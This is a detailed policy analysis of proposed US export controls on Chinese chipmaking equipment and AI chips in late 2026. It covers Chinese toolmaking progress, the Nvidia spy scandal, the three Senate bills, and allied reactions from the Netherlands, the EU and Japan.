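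The AI Futures Project doesn't expect Chinese machines to be used to produce 7 nm chips commercially until the mid-2030s. One of its methods matches Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's 2007 machines. ASML took eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that. Adding these intervals to 2025 gives a range of 2033 to 2036. A second method, which compares the histories of the Chinese and world industries, gives 2032 to 2038.

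The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can build machines in volume before fabs can reliably make 7 nm chips on them. The slower forecast predates the July news, but five machines in testing don't justify discarding it. Its weakness is that it relies on the history of one company, ASML. As the AI Futures Project acknowledges, Chinese engineers can copy solutions that ASML had to discover, and former ASML employees and AI tools can help them. But China's parts suppliers are much weaker than ASML's were. Even on UBS's faster forecast, China would not have a large supply of its own machines before about 2028.

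Chinese EUV machines are further off. A prototype in Shenzhen generates EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by late 2025. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. The AI Futures Project puts commercial production between 2037 and 2044.

### Chinese etching and deposition machines

China is much stronger in etching and deposition. Naura, which makes both kinds of machine, was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025, ahead of KLA. Naura took in about 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of that year, up from 6 billion in all of 2020. Revenue and profit at AMEC, its main Chinese competitor in etching, grew by more than 30 percent in 2025.

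Domestic firms supplied over 40 percent of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, according to Chinese industry figures. Their share of lithography equipment was 18 percent, mostly machines for older chips and packaging. Their share of all equipment was 35 percent, up from about 10 percent three years earlier.

Market share does not prove that the machines are good enough for advanced chips. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools good enough, or nearly so, for such chips, though probably slower. McGuire was more skeptical in 2025, saying that the five big American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers held the entire market for advanced versions. He also estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could make nothing better than 90 nm chips. That estimate probably reflects the limits of Chinese lithography more than the quality of Naura's tools,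 since the weakest machine limits what a fab can make.

Some Chinese executives are cautious too. In March 2026, a founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura and YMTC were among those who called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

### Buying ahead of the ban

ASML's production limits how many machines Chinese fabs could stockpile before the deadline. At its 2025 rate, the company would make about 54 immersion machines in 150 days and 86 in 240. Other customers would want some of them, but even if ASML sold every one to China, 150 days of production would add less than a fifth to a stock of 300.

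ASML's sales in the first half of 2026 showed no sign of a rush by Chinese buyers, although Congress had been considering the bill since April. China accounted for about 16 percent of the company's net sales, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. But machines arrive months after customers order them, so a rush might show up in sales only later.

Spare parts are easier to store than machines and probably matter more. ASML had 12 warehouse and logistics centers in China in 2023, and TrendForce expects fabs to build up their own stocks. A fab with several spare lasers could keep running longer, but it would still be in trouble when a part it had not stored broke.

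### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Allied governments may object that more controls would push China to build its own chipmaking machines faster, according to CNAS. Critics of the bill say Chinese chipmakers could take apart and copy the lithography machines they already have, IO+ reports.

The argument is strongest where controls change what fabs buy. Toolmakers improve their machines by testing them in working fabs, but Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines because ASML's give them better yields and speed. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab. A ban would leave fabs little choice but to use domestic machines. Orders for Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning machines have already surged as fabs responded to earlier controls.

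Copying chipmaking machines is harder than critics suggest. TrendForce cited an alleged failed attempt to reverse-engineer an ASML machine as an example of how such work can ruin valuable equipment. The report is unconfirmed and is weak evidence of what a larger effort could achieve.

Supporters reply that China's government wants self-sufficiency whatever the US does. It made domestic chipmaking a goal in its 2015 industrial plan, years before the broad controls, and since the end of 2025 it has required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic firms. Feith points to solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, where China became a leader without comparable US controls. CNAS adds that the current rules also help China, because Chinese engineers learn from imported machines and from the companies that service them. Congressman John Moolenaar told *Het Financieele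 Dagblad* that Beijing would eventually use ASML's machines to push the company out of the market.

These replies show that China would pursue self-sufficiency without the bill, but not that it would do so at the same speed. Feith's examples come from industries with few controls, so they can't show how controls affect the pace. Growth in domestic sales since 2022 suggests that controls speed up the adoption of Chinese tools.

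Unlike earlier controls, however, the bill would also cut off the components that Chinese toolmakers can still buy from U.S. allies. Aishengna would gain customers who could no longer buy from ASML, but it would lose the Japanese parts it needs to build machines for them. This would probably slow production in the first few years and strengthen the incentive to develop Chinese parts.

### Limits on machines and limits on AI chips

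A ban on selling finished AI chips almost immediately reduces the computing power that China can add. A ban on chipmaking machines affects Chinese AI through what the fabs can produce, so its effect would be small in 2027 and would grow over the following years. If signed in late December 2026, the bill as introduced would not require controls before May 2027, and fabs would still have their existing machines and spare parts then. FDD Action's claim that the bill would deny China the equipment it needs to challenge American leadership in AI "from 2027 onward" is therefore too optimistic.

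Once controls on chipmaking machines took hold, their effect would last longer than that of controls on chips. CNAS says AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while controls on machines limit how many replacements China can make. Machines are also harder to smuggle, since they are large and need skilled installation. The MATCH Act would not affect chips already smuggled into China, which an estimate cited by Feith puts at the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

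Controls on chip sales and controls on chipmaking machines depend on each other. If American companies could sell China plenty of advanced chips, restricting Huawei's production would do little to slow Chinese AI. If Washington blocked those sales, Chinese companies would rely more on Huawei, and the machines that make its chips would matter more. Huawei's output is so small next to America's that even halving it would barely change the present balance. The bill's supporters would gain more from preventing the expansion that McGuire considers almost certain under current rules.

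### Likely effects by type of machine

The evidence is strongest that a ban on selling immersion lithography machines would slow Chinese chipmaking. China would find it hard to expand 7 nm production until its own machines were ready, probably not before 2028 and perhaps much later, though fabs could still move existing machines from older chips to advanced ones. The servicing ban would probably reduce output gradually over several years. Output would collapse within a year only if China had small stockpiles and the ban were strictly enforced against suppliers of parts and chemicals, including Japanese ones.

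A ban on sales of etching and deposition machines would mainly move orders from foreign companies to the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC. Chinese fabs might need more machines to do the same work, and the most demanding steps could be done less well. Cutting off components might do more damage than banning finished machines, because it would affect everything Chinese toolmakers produce.

Inspection and measuring machines are a weak point for China that the bill might largely miss. Domestic firms supplied only 25 percent of measuring equipment in 2025, and a fab that cannot find faults struggles to improve its yields. But advanced Chinese fabs have already lost KLA's support, and other fabs could keep buying most wafer inspection machines unless officials added those machines to the bill's minimum list.

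## November 2026: the Nvidia scandal and Schumer's call for three bills

The Senate package that included the MATCH Act had stalled in July. It returned to the news because of a scandal at Nvidia, which does not make or sell the machines the bill would control.

### From the first reports to Huang's reinstatement

In late October 2026, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had been watching a woman close to Jensen Huang and suspected her of spying for China. Journalists identified her as Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen not related to him. She is a former executive of Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips. *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized* (Mesa, 2026) cites *Times* reporting that US intelligence officials believe she was recruited by the Ministry of State Security, China's main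 civilian intelligence agency.

On November 8, Jensen Huang acknowledged an extramarital affair but did not publicly name the woman. The same day, Nvidia's board announced that independent directors, working with outside lawyers, would investigate whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the accusations groundless and an attempt to smear Beijing, IANS reported.

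President Trump defended Huang, calling him an "honorable guy". He said on November 9 that he had spoken with Huang that day, that Huang had "absolutely no idea that the person in question was a spy", and that he believed him. News reports said that officials had raised the suspicions with Trump in late 2025, but Trump said that he had learned of them "not too long ago" and had not heard about them during his trip to China in May. Asked about an intelligence memo, he acknowledged that someone might have mentioned it.

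Huang resigned around November 11, the date given in *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After US Talks* (Williams, 2026). The board reinstated him on November 23. Days earlier, its chair had said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

The board said that it was satisfied with Huang's candor and that his return posed "no national security risk", a conclusion it based on advice from senior US officials (Tsai, 2026, *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang*). Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do" (PBS News, 2026, *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress*). The board's assurance about national security is weak evidence because the board relied on an administration that wanted Huang back, and its own independent directors still haven't finished their inquiry.

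### What has and has not been established

Jensen Huang admitted the affair. The claim that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence rests on news reports that US officials believe it, and the public has not seen their evidence. When Schumer spoke on November 10, no investigation had found that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that anyone had obtained Nvidia's secrets through him. In later testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, he denied giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

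There is firmer evidence that Nvidia's chips have reached China illegally. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, who had repeatedly dismissed such claims, conceded in December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into the country. But a smuggled chip doesn't prove that Nvidia knew what the buyer would do, and Huang says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

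Schumer went further on November 24, accusing Huang of shipping advanced chips to China in violation of export control law, according to AsiaOne's *Schumer accuses Nvidia CEO of violating US export control law* (2026). No court or agency had found that Huang had done so. By the end of the month, federal investigators were examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026). California's attorney general has also subpoenaed Nvidia.

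### Schumer's speech of November 10

In a Senate floor speech a week after the midterm elections, Schumer asked Congress to quickly pass the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act to keep sensitive American technology from potential adversaries. He also demanded an immediate briefing for the House and Senate intelligence committees on alleged Chinese efforts to get information from Nvidia and other American AI companies.

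Schumer spent much of the speech on Trump, calling for a "full accounting for Trump's failure to address foreign espionage" in the technology industry. He complained that Trump had invited Huang to join him in Beijing and had accepted $25 million from Nvidia for a new White House ballroom. He also wanted Congress to investigate whether Nvidia's lobbying had influenced national security decisions, including the loosening of export controls, according to *「保護美國不是保護朋友」 舒默斥特朗普處理黃仁勳事件失職* (2026), a Reuters report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報).

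Schumer made some of the same points more bluntly online. ChinaTechNews.com's *‘He did nothing about it’* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that aides had briefed Trump "over A YEAR AGO" about an affair with "a Chinese spy". Both phrases go further than the public evidence. The reported briefing was in late 2025, roughly a year before the speech, and officials' suspicions about the woman have not been confirmed. Nobody has shown that the gift or Huang's advice changed a licensing decision, though Congress can reasonably ask whether they did.

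All three bills predated the scandal. Schumer had cosponsored the MATCH Act since April, and senators had put all three bills in the proposed defense package in July. In December 2025 he had already attacked Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, in a speech published as Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) covered his September 2026 press conference with Warren and Andy Kim about Trump's dealings with Beijing, held on the day Trump met Xi Jinping.

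The scandal did make the existing package more urgent. It gave senators a news story that voters could follow when Congress had only weeks left to finish the defense bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Schumer would then be better placed to help them, because his party's senators have chosen him as majority leader in the new Congress (Dupree, 2026, *Republicans demand more answers on NVIDIA scandal*). He would control the Senate's schedule, but Trump could still veto a bill.

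### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The Trump administration bars exports to China of Nvidia's most advanced chips, such as the Blackwell generation. It allows exports of less advanced ones, such as the H200, under a rule that the Commerce Department published in January 2026.

The Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would write much of this policy into law. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes it as affirming the president's ban on exporting the most advanced chips and extending it for 18 months. For the less advanced chips, the Commerce Department could no longer give blanket approvals. Companies would need a license before sending advanced chips to a country of concern, and before approving one the department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not do any of the following:

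- reduce the supply of chips to the United States or use up factory capacity that other customers need
- violate existing controls on particular buyers and uses
- help unauthorized parties to use the chips remotely

The first test reflects Nvidia's reliance on other companies' fabs, where an order for China takes up production capacity that an American customer might have wanted. In 2025 the Senate passed an earlier bill by Banks, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made sellers offer their chips to American companies first.

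According to Reuters, the Senate provisions would give Congress more power to review chip sales. Banks's summary mentions certifications to Congress but no vote on individual sales. The House version, introduced by Brian Mast, goes further, with a process based on the one for foreign arms sales. Congress would get notice of a planned sale and could pass a resolution to block it. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

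Banks and Schumer both want the bill, but Banks says it will "reinforce President Trump's policy", while Schumer presents it as a remedy for Trump's failures. As Banks describes it, the bill gives each of them some of what he wants. For 18 months, it would stop Trump from allowing Blackwell sales to China, even if he changed his mind. It would not ban the H200 sales that Schumer attacked in 2025, but it would make each one harder to approve.

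### The Chip Security Act

The second companion bill concerns chips after they leave the United States. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced it in 2025. It would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be or that someone had tampered with it.

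One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a message. A server in Singapore sends the chip a coded request, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server records how long the exchange took. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, cannot reply in under 25 milliseconds, and over fiber-optic cable it would need nearly 40. A chip in Singapore can reply within a few milliseconds, so a chip registered there that never replies in less than 40 is probably somewhere else.

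This method can rule out a false location, but it can't pinpoint the true one because a slow network also delays replies. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, although an unexplained loss of contact would be a reason to inspect the site. The method also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting computing power over the internet from a data center in Malaysia whose chips are all where their owner said they would be.

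The industry has questioned whether tracking is feasible, but *MIT Technology Review* reported that Nvidia privately confirmed it could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Faces Lawmakers Over China Chip Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia has since deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. This weakens the technical objection to the Chip Security Act, at least for Nvidia's own chips.

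| Bill | What it controls | Whom it binds | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Licensed sales of AI chips to China and other countries of concern | Chip designers such as Nvidia, and the officials who grant licenses | An administration can loosen the limits on legal sales by itself |
| Chip Security Act | The location of AI chips after export | Companies that export the chips | Buyers can move chips to China without the seller or the government noticing |
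| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines, their parts and their servicing | American and allied toolmakers, and the officials who must negotiate with allies | Allied companies can sell and repair machines where American ones cannot |

The Reuters report describes the MATCH Act provision as urging allies to limit their sales but omits the threat of American rules for allied companies. It also places all three measures in the Senate's version of the defense bill, although the Senate had not adopted the package.

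### From smuggled chips to chipmaking machines

Of the three bills, the Chip Security Act is the most relevant to the suspicions about Megaspeed. If a company in Singapore bought chips legally and then moved them to China, a location check could reveal it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would do less, because the sale to Singapore would not be an export to a country of concern. Sending the chips on to China would need a license, but smugglers already ignore that requirement. The MATCH Act would not address such a case.

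The best argument for passing the bills together is that they reinforce one another. If the two chip bills worked, Chinese AI companies would depend more on Huawei, so limits on the machines that make its chips would matter more. Cotton, who has warned the administration about both smuggling and remote access, called the Megaspeed affair "just the tip of the iceberg", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

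This argument is sound, but it makes the value of the MATCH Act depend partly on the other two bills. One estimate is that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power, and if that smuggling continued, a ban on lithography machines would not affect that supply. The evidence of smuggling is therefore a reason to pass the Chip Security Act, and only indirectly the MATCH Act.

Schumer's complaint about lobbying also suggests a reason to put export controls on both chips and chipmaking machines into law, since the head of a company might otherwise persuade a president to relax them. There is less evidence that lobbying has influenced the controls on machines. The administration made no substantive change to those controls in its first year and a half, but it may have had other reasons, such as preserving its trade truce with Beijing. Nvidia's lobbying would not explain the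 lack of change, since Nvidia does not sell machines.

The MATCH Act would also remove too little discretion to support this argument, because officials would still decide whether allied rules were good enough. The Senate bill, which Schumer cosponsors, would limit their discretion more than the later House texts would.

None of the three bills is designed to prevent espionage. If Chinese intelligence did learn Nvidia's secrets, the remedies would be better security inside AI companies and better counterintelligence. Neither location checks on exported chips nor a ban on servicing etching machines would help. The intelligence briefing was the only part of Schumer's call that dealt directly with the spying allegation.

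### Democrats' and Republicans' reasons

Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, who both sit on the Banking Committee, issued a joint statement shortly before Schumer's speech. They said they had urged the Commerce Department in March to reconsider Nvidia's export licenses for China and conduct a full national security review. They alleged that Nvidia had since won approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips there, some of them to companies with reported links to the Chinese military. They wanted the department to take "immediate action to close export control loopholes", which it could do without waiting for Congress.

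Nash's overview gives the allegation about licenses some support, since it mentions documents showing that the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. The military connection is harder to assess. The *New York Times* reported in June that the Chinese military had been openly seeking Nvidia's chips since 2019. This is good evidence of demand, but it does not show how many chips the military received or what it did with them. Huang has called such worries overblown.

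Talking Points Memo also cites Russian weapons. In August, Ukrainian investigators reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module, in a new Russian cruise missile. The *Times* reported that attack drones carrying the same module had killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July, and that the module controlled when they struck, without a human pilot's approval. Nvidia said it did not sell the Jetson line in Russia but that the modules were available from resellers. The case is disturbing, but it does little to support these bills, which deal mainly with powerful data center chips and the machines that make advanced chips. The Jetson is a small product that is easy to get through ordinary resellers.

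For Democrats, distrust of the administration matters at least as much as the military argument. On November 12, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional committees that handle trade, began investigating how the administration came to take a cut of Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies. They told the Commerce Department to keep its records on those decisions (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden and Neal Begin to Investigate Administration Scheme*, 2026). Warren and Chris Coons of Delaware made a similar demand for Nvidia records (Sinkewicz, *Democratic senators demand NVIDIA records from Trump administration*, 2026). A government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve it, and the required certifications would at least force officials to justify their approvals in writing.

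Warren had been pressing for legislation before the scandal became public. In June, she and other Banking Committee members asked for a committee vote on bipartisan bills to keep advanced chips out of China (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). At the December hearing, she said the main questions were about how Huang had profited at the expense of national security and why the government had let him, "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

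Republican supporters have mostly talked about competition with China and avoided blaming Trump. Banks argued in July that whoever won an AI race "powered by the advanced chips" would have military superiority. The House Republicans in charge of the relevant committees also supported tighter controls before the scandal. Mast wrote the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, and his committee approved the MATCH Act. John Moolenaar was one of the MATCH Act's first cosponsors. After they questioned Huang privately on December 1, Mast accused him of "willful blindness", and Moolenaar called him naive about the Chinese Communist Party.

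In April, the MATCH Act's sponsors also wanted to give American toolmakers equal terms with ASML and Tokyo Electron. That reason applies most directly to this bill, although it had little to do with the November debate. It also appeals to members who might not want to restrict Nvidia's sales, because the two chip bills would reduce American companies' sales, while the MATCH Act would partly protect them from foreign competition. A senator can therefore support the MATCH Act without taking a position on Huang.

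Huang's return on November 23 hardened opinion in Congress. Schumer said the administration's haste showed "the need for Congress to act" and promised bipartisan work on policies to stop powerful technology from reaching the Chinese military (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Schumer puts Nvidia, Trump on notice after Huang reinstatement*). A day later, Talking Points Memo wrote that many Republicans were signaling support for tighter controls, "possibly with a veto-proof majority".

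Nobody had counted the votes behind that estimate. It relies on Republicans including Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, but he was talking about the Banking Committee under Warren, whom he already called its chairman. He predicted the committee would "put the screws to these people", even if other Republicans lost interest under pressure from Trump. His remark sounds more like a promise of tough oversight than a commitment to vote for a bill.

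The committee vote of 36 to 8 for the MATCH Act was well above two-thirds, but the full House had passed its defense bill by only four votes. Members who like the chip controls might not vote to override a veto, because doing so would also enact the rest of the defense bill. But Congress did override Trump's veto of an earlier defense bill in January 2021, with large majorities in both chambers.

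### The case for leaving the bills out

Huang has made the best-known case against tighter chip controls. He argues that blocking Nvidia's sales to China, the world's largest semiconductor market, would leave that market to Chinese rivals whose products can already do much of what Nvidia's can. In his written testimony, he said more broadly that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. As Nvidia's chief executive, he has an obvious financial interest in this view, but it could still be right. Chinese toolmakers grew under earlier equipment controls, which suggests that restrictions help domestic suppliers.

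Huang's argument is mainly an objection to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit what Nvidia can sell. The Chip Security Act would not prevent legal sales, though it could add costs and make some foreign customers uneasy about chips that report their location. His argument almost supports the MATCH Act. If the danger is that Huawei will replace Nvidia in China, limiting the machines that make Huawei's chips would reduce it. Nvidia could even benefit from the bill if Washington still let it sell to China and Beijing did not retaliate against the company.

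One could argue more cautiously that Congress should not legislate in the middle of a scandal, while the investigations are unfinished. Tsai, a software developer who follows the industry, complained that the reporting was full of innuendo and contradictions. He was still unsure whether Alice Huang was a spy or whether Nvidia had broken any export rules. The Commerce Department can also act under its existing powers, as it did when it restricted the seven Asian firms.

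Waiting for the investigations makes some sense for the two chip bills, because investigators might learn how the smugglers worked and therefore whether location checks would have caught them. It makes much less sense for the MATCH Act, since nothing investigators could learn about Huang or Megaspeed would change how much Chinese fabs depend on ASML. The administration had also left its existing powers over chipmaking equipment largely unused.

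A better reason to hold back the MATCH Act, unrelated to Nvidia, is that the Senate bill still contains the loosely worded clause on business partners that the House replacement dropped. Members normally correct such mistakes in committee votes and floor debates, and the Senate package had been through neither. If negotiators hurried it into the defense bill because of the scandal, they would have to reconcile four versions in private within a few weeks.

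## How the Netherlands, Japan, the EU and China responded

Dutch ministers had been lobbying against the MATCH Act since at least June, and its link to the defense bill gave them a deadline. On November 26, Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the link had made the act much more likely to pass soon. His "main priority", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), was to have the act removed from the defense bill. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has reason to publicize quarrels between Washington and its allies, but the Dutch press reported the speech in much the same terms.

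### The Dutch government and parliament

The Netherlands mainly objects that each country decides its own export controls, especially when they concern its national security. In mid-November the Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

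States normally regulate what happens on their own territory and what their own citizens and companies do. Neither basis gives the United States jurisdiction when ASML ships a machine from the Netherlands to Shanghai. Washington relies instead on a product's American content, which is substantial in a lithography machine but very small in a water pump with a single chip. The Dutch argument is therefore much stronger against controls on products like the pump than against controls on lithography machines.

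Sjoerdsma also said the restrictions go "too far" because they cover technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). The bill as introduced does cover such technology. For example, it would keep cleaning machines from fabs that make only older chips. His objection applies less to immersion lithography machines, because a fab that buys one to make car chips could later use it to make 7 nm chips.

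He also complained of a double standard, because Washington lets Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to China while asking its allies for tighter controls. "That doesn't add up," he said, as quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). This is a fair criticism of the Trump administration, but not of Schumer and other sponsors, who want to restrict those chip sales as well.

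Members of Prime Minister Rob Jetten's cabinet were in Washington in late June to discuss the bill, their second such visit in a short period. Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). By November he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill.

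If Congress passes the MATCH Act anyway, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it, and to limit the damage by working with the EU, possibly through countermeasures, according to a Reuters report that Ma cites. Asking for lenient enforcement is realistic because the bill gives US officials considerable discretion.

Some Dutch lawmakers wanted a stronger public response. On November 27, ten of them submitted a motion asking the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. Another lawmaker, Nicole Maes, called the bill "disastrous for ASML" and therefore for the Dutch economy. In early December, the parliament wrote directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

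Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen discussed the bill during a visit to Beijing on November 25, according to ANP's *Berendsen bespreekt mogelijke nieuwe VS-restricties ASML in China* (2026). He said the government was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed" and opposed unilateral decisions with extraterritorial effect (The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). The Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers also issued a declaration endorsing continued talks on semiconductors and export controls. Berendsen went no further than Sjoerdsma did in parliament the next day, but because he promised in Beijing to stop an American law, the bill's supporters could easily use his words to argue for it.

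### The European Commission and Germany

On November 30, Sjoerdsma raised the matter at a meeting of EU trade ministers in Brussels. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to a Politico report relayed by Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). A South Korean trade paper gave the same list in *EU, 美 대중 반도체 장비 수출 통제 'MATCH 법안'에 공동 반발* (이, 2026). Several ministers raised the bill with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who joined by video.

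After the meeting, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He offered closer coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". The EU says it shares the American aim but objects to the coercion, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

Šefčovič also called Europe's existing controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", as Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported. But the sponsors' main complaint is about sales and repairs that Dutch law allows, so even well-enforced EU controls may permit much more than Washington wants.

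National governments issue export licenses, so the Commission's main leverage is trade policy. It was already considering retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). The EU could respond using two existing laws. The 1996 "blocking statute" forbids European companies to obey the foreign laws it lists, and the EU could add the MATCH Act. The Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023 allows tariffs and other trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure to change a member state's policy. Before the EU can use it, at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 percent of the population, have to agree that coercion is taking place, so the six countries that opposed the bill on November 30 would not be enough.

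Two German companies have a stake in ASML's sales. Zeiss makes the optics for its machines, and Trumpf makes the powerful lasers for its EUV machines. Zeiss warned that the American measures would place a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies and could disrupt chip supply chains. Losing the Chinese market for immersion machines would hurt Zeiss more directly than Trumpf's EUV business, because ASML doesn't sell EUV machines to China.

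### Japan

Japan's position is much harder to establish. The November reports quote Dutch, French and EU officials who oppose the bill, but no Japanese official, and the Japanese government has made no known public statement for or against it. Japan's toolmakers face the same threat as ASML, so their government may well share the Dutch view and be objecting in private. It may also prefer to let Washington impose the controls and take the blame.

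Japan's government has good reasons to keep quiet. Its relations with China have been strained since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In June 2026, China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 20 Japanese entities and put 20 more on a watch list (China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*, 2026).

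In September, China began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical for depositing thin films on chips, to pay customs deposits of up to 99.2 percent while it investigates whether Japanese companies sold the chemical too cheaply. Minoru Kihara, the Japanese government's chief spokesman, protested and said Tokyo would "respond appropriately", according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026). Japan might face similar measures if it adopted controls matching those of the United States, although neither Chinese measure was a response to the MATCH Act. Openly opposing the bill would also be awkward, because Japan depends on the United States for military protection against China.

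### What ASML and the Japanese toolmakers could lose

ASML's Chinese business is already shrinking as a share of its sales, mostly because demand for AI chips has raised sales elsewhere.

| Measure | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of sales, 2025 | 29.1 percent | ASML |
| China's share of sales, first half of 2026 | About 16 percent | ASML |
| China's expected share, all of 2026 | About 20 percent | ASML |
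| Chinese sales at risk | Up to $9 billion | *Het Financieele Dagblad*, cited by IO+ |
| Service revenue at risk | $1 billion to $1.5 billion | Figure "usually cited", according to IO+ |
| Possible loss of revenue in 2028 | 10 percent | JPMorgan, as reported in the Taiwanese press |

China's share in the second half would have to be about 23 or 24 percent to reach 20 percent for the whole year. Some of that increase could come from Chinese fabs buying ahead of a ban, though ordinary delivery schedules could also explain it.

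*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter and a net profit of €5 billion. At that rate, a fifth of its annual sales would be about €9.4 billion, so the $9 billion estimate covers most of its sales in China. Sjoerdsma warned that ASML could be unable to do business there at all. That is close to true for sales of immersion machines to Chinese-owned fabs, but the bill tries to exempt existing foreign-owned fabs.

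*美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports the JPMorgan estimate but does not explain the bank's calculation. The bank may expect China's share to fall by 2028 even without the bill, or expect other customers to buy some of the machines that Chinese fabs could not. Either way, a 10 percent loss would be serious but hardly "disastrous" for a company growing this fast.

ASML's servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter, more than a quarter of its sales. At that rate, service revenue of $1 billion to $1.5 billion from China would be at most about a tenth of its annual total. ChinaTalk wrote that servicing machines in China brings in as much as 25 percent of a company's income, which is far too high for ASML.

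There are no comparable estimates for the Japanese companies, though the trade data suggest that Japan as a whole has more to lose than the Netherlands. Its equipment exports to China averaged $7 billion a year from 2020 through 2025, against about $5.8 billion for the Dutch. How much of this the bill would stop depends on each company's products:

- Tokyo Electron would lose whatever part of its $1.23 billion in yearly sales to restricted Chinese customers went to covered facilities. Elsewhere in China it could keep selling etching and deposition machines that Chinese firms already match.
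- Nikon's best machines, its immersion ones, would fall directly under the ban, but it sells few of them.
- Canon makes older kinds of lithography machine. They would escape the countrywide ban only if officials left them off the list, but it too would lose any covered facilities as customers.

### China's reaction and its means of retaliation

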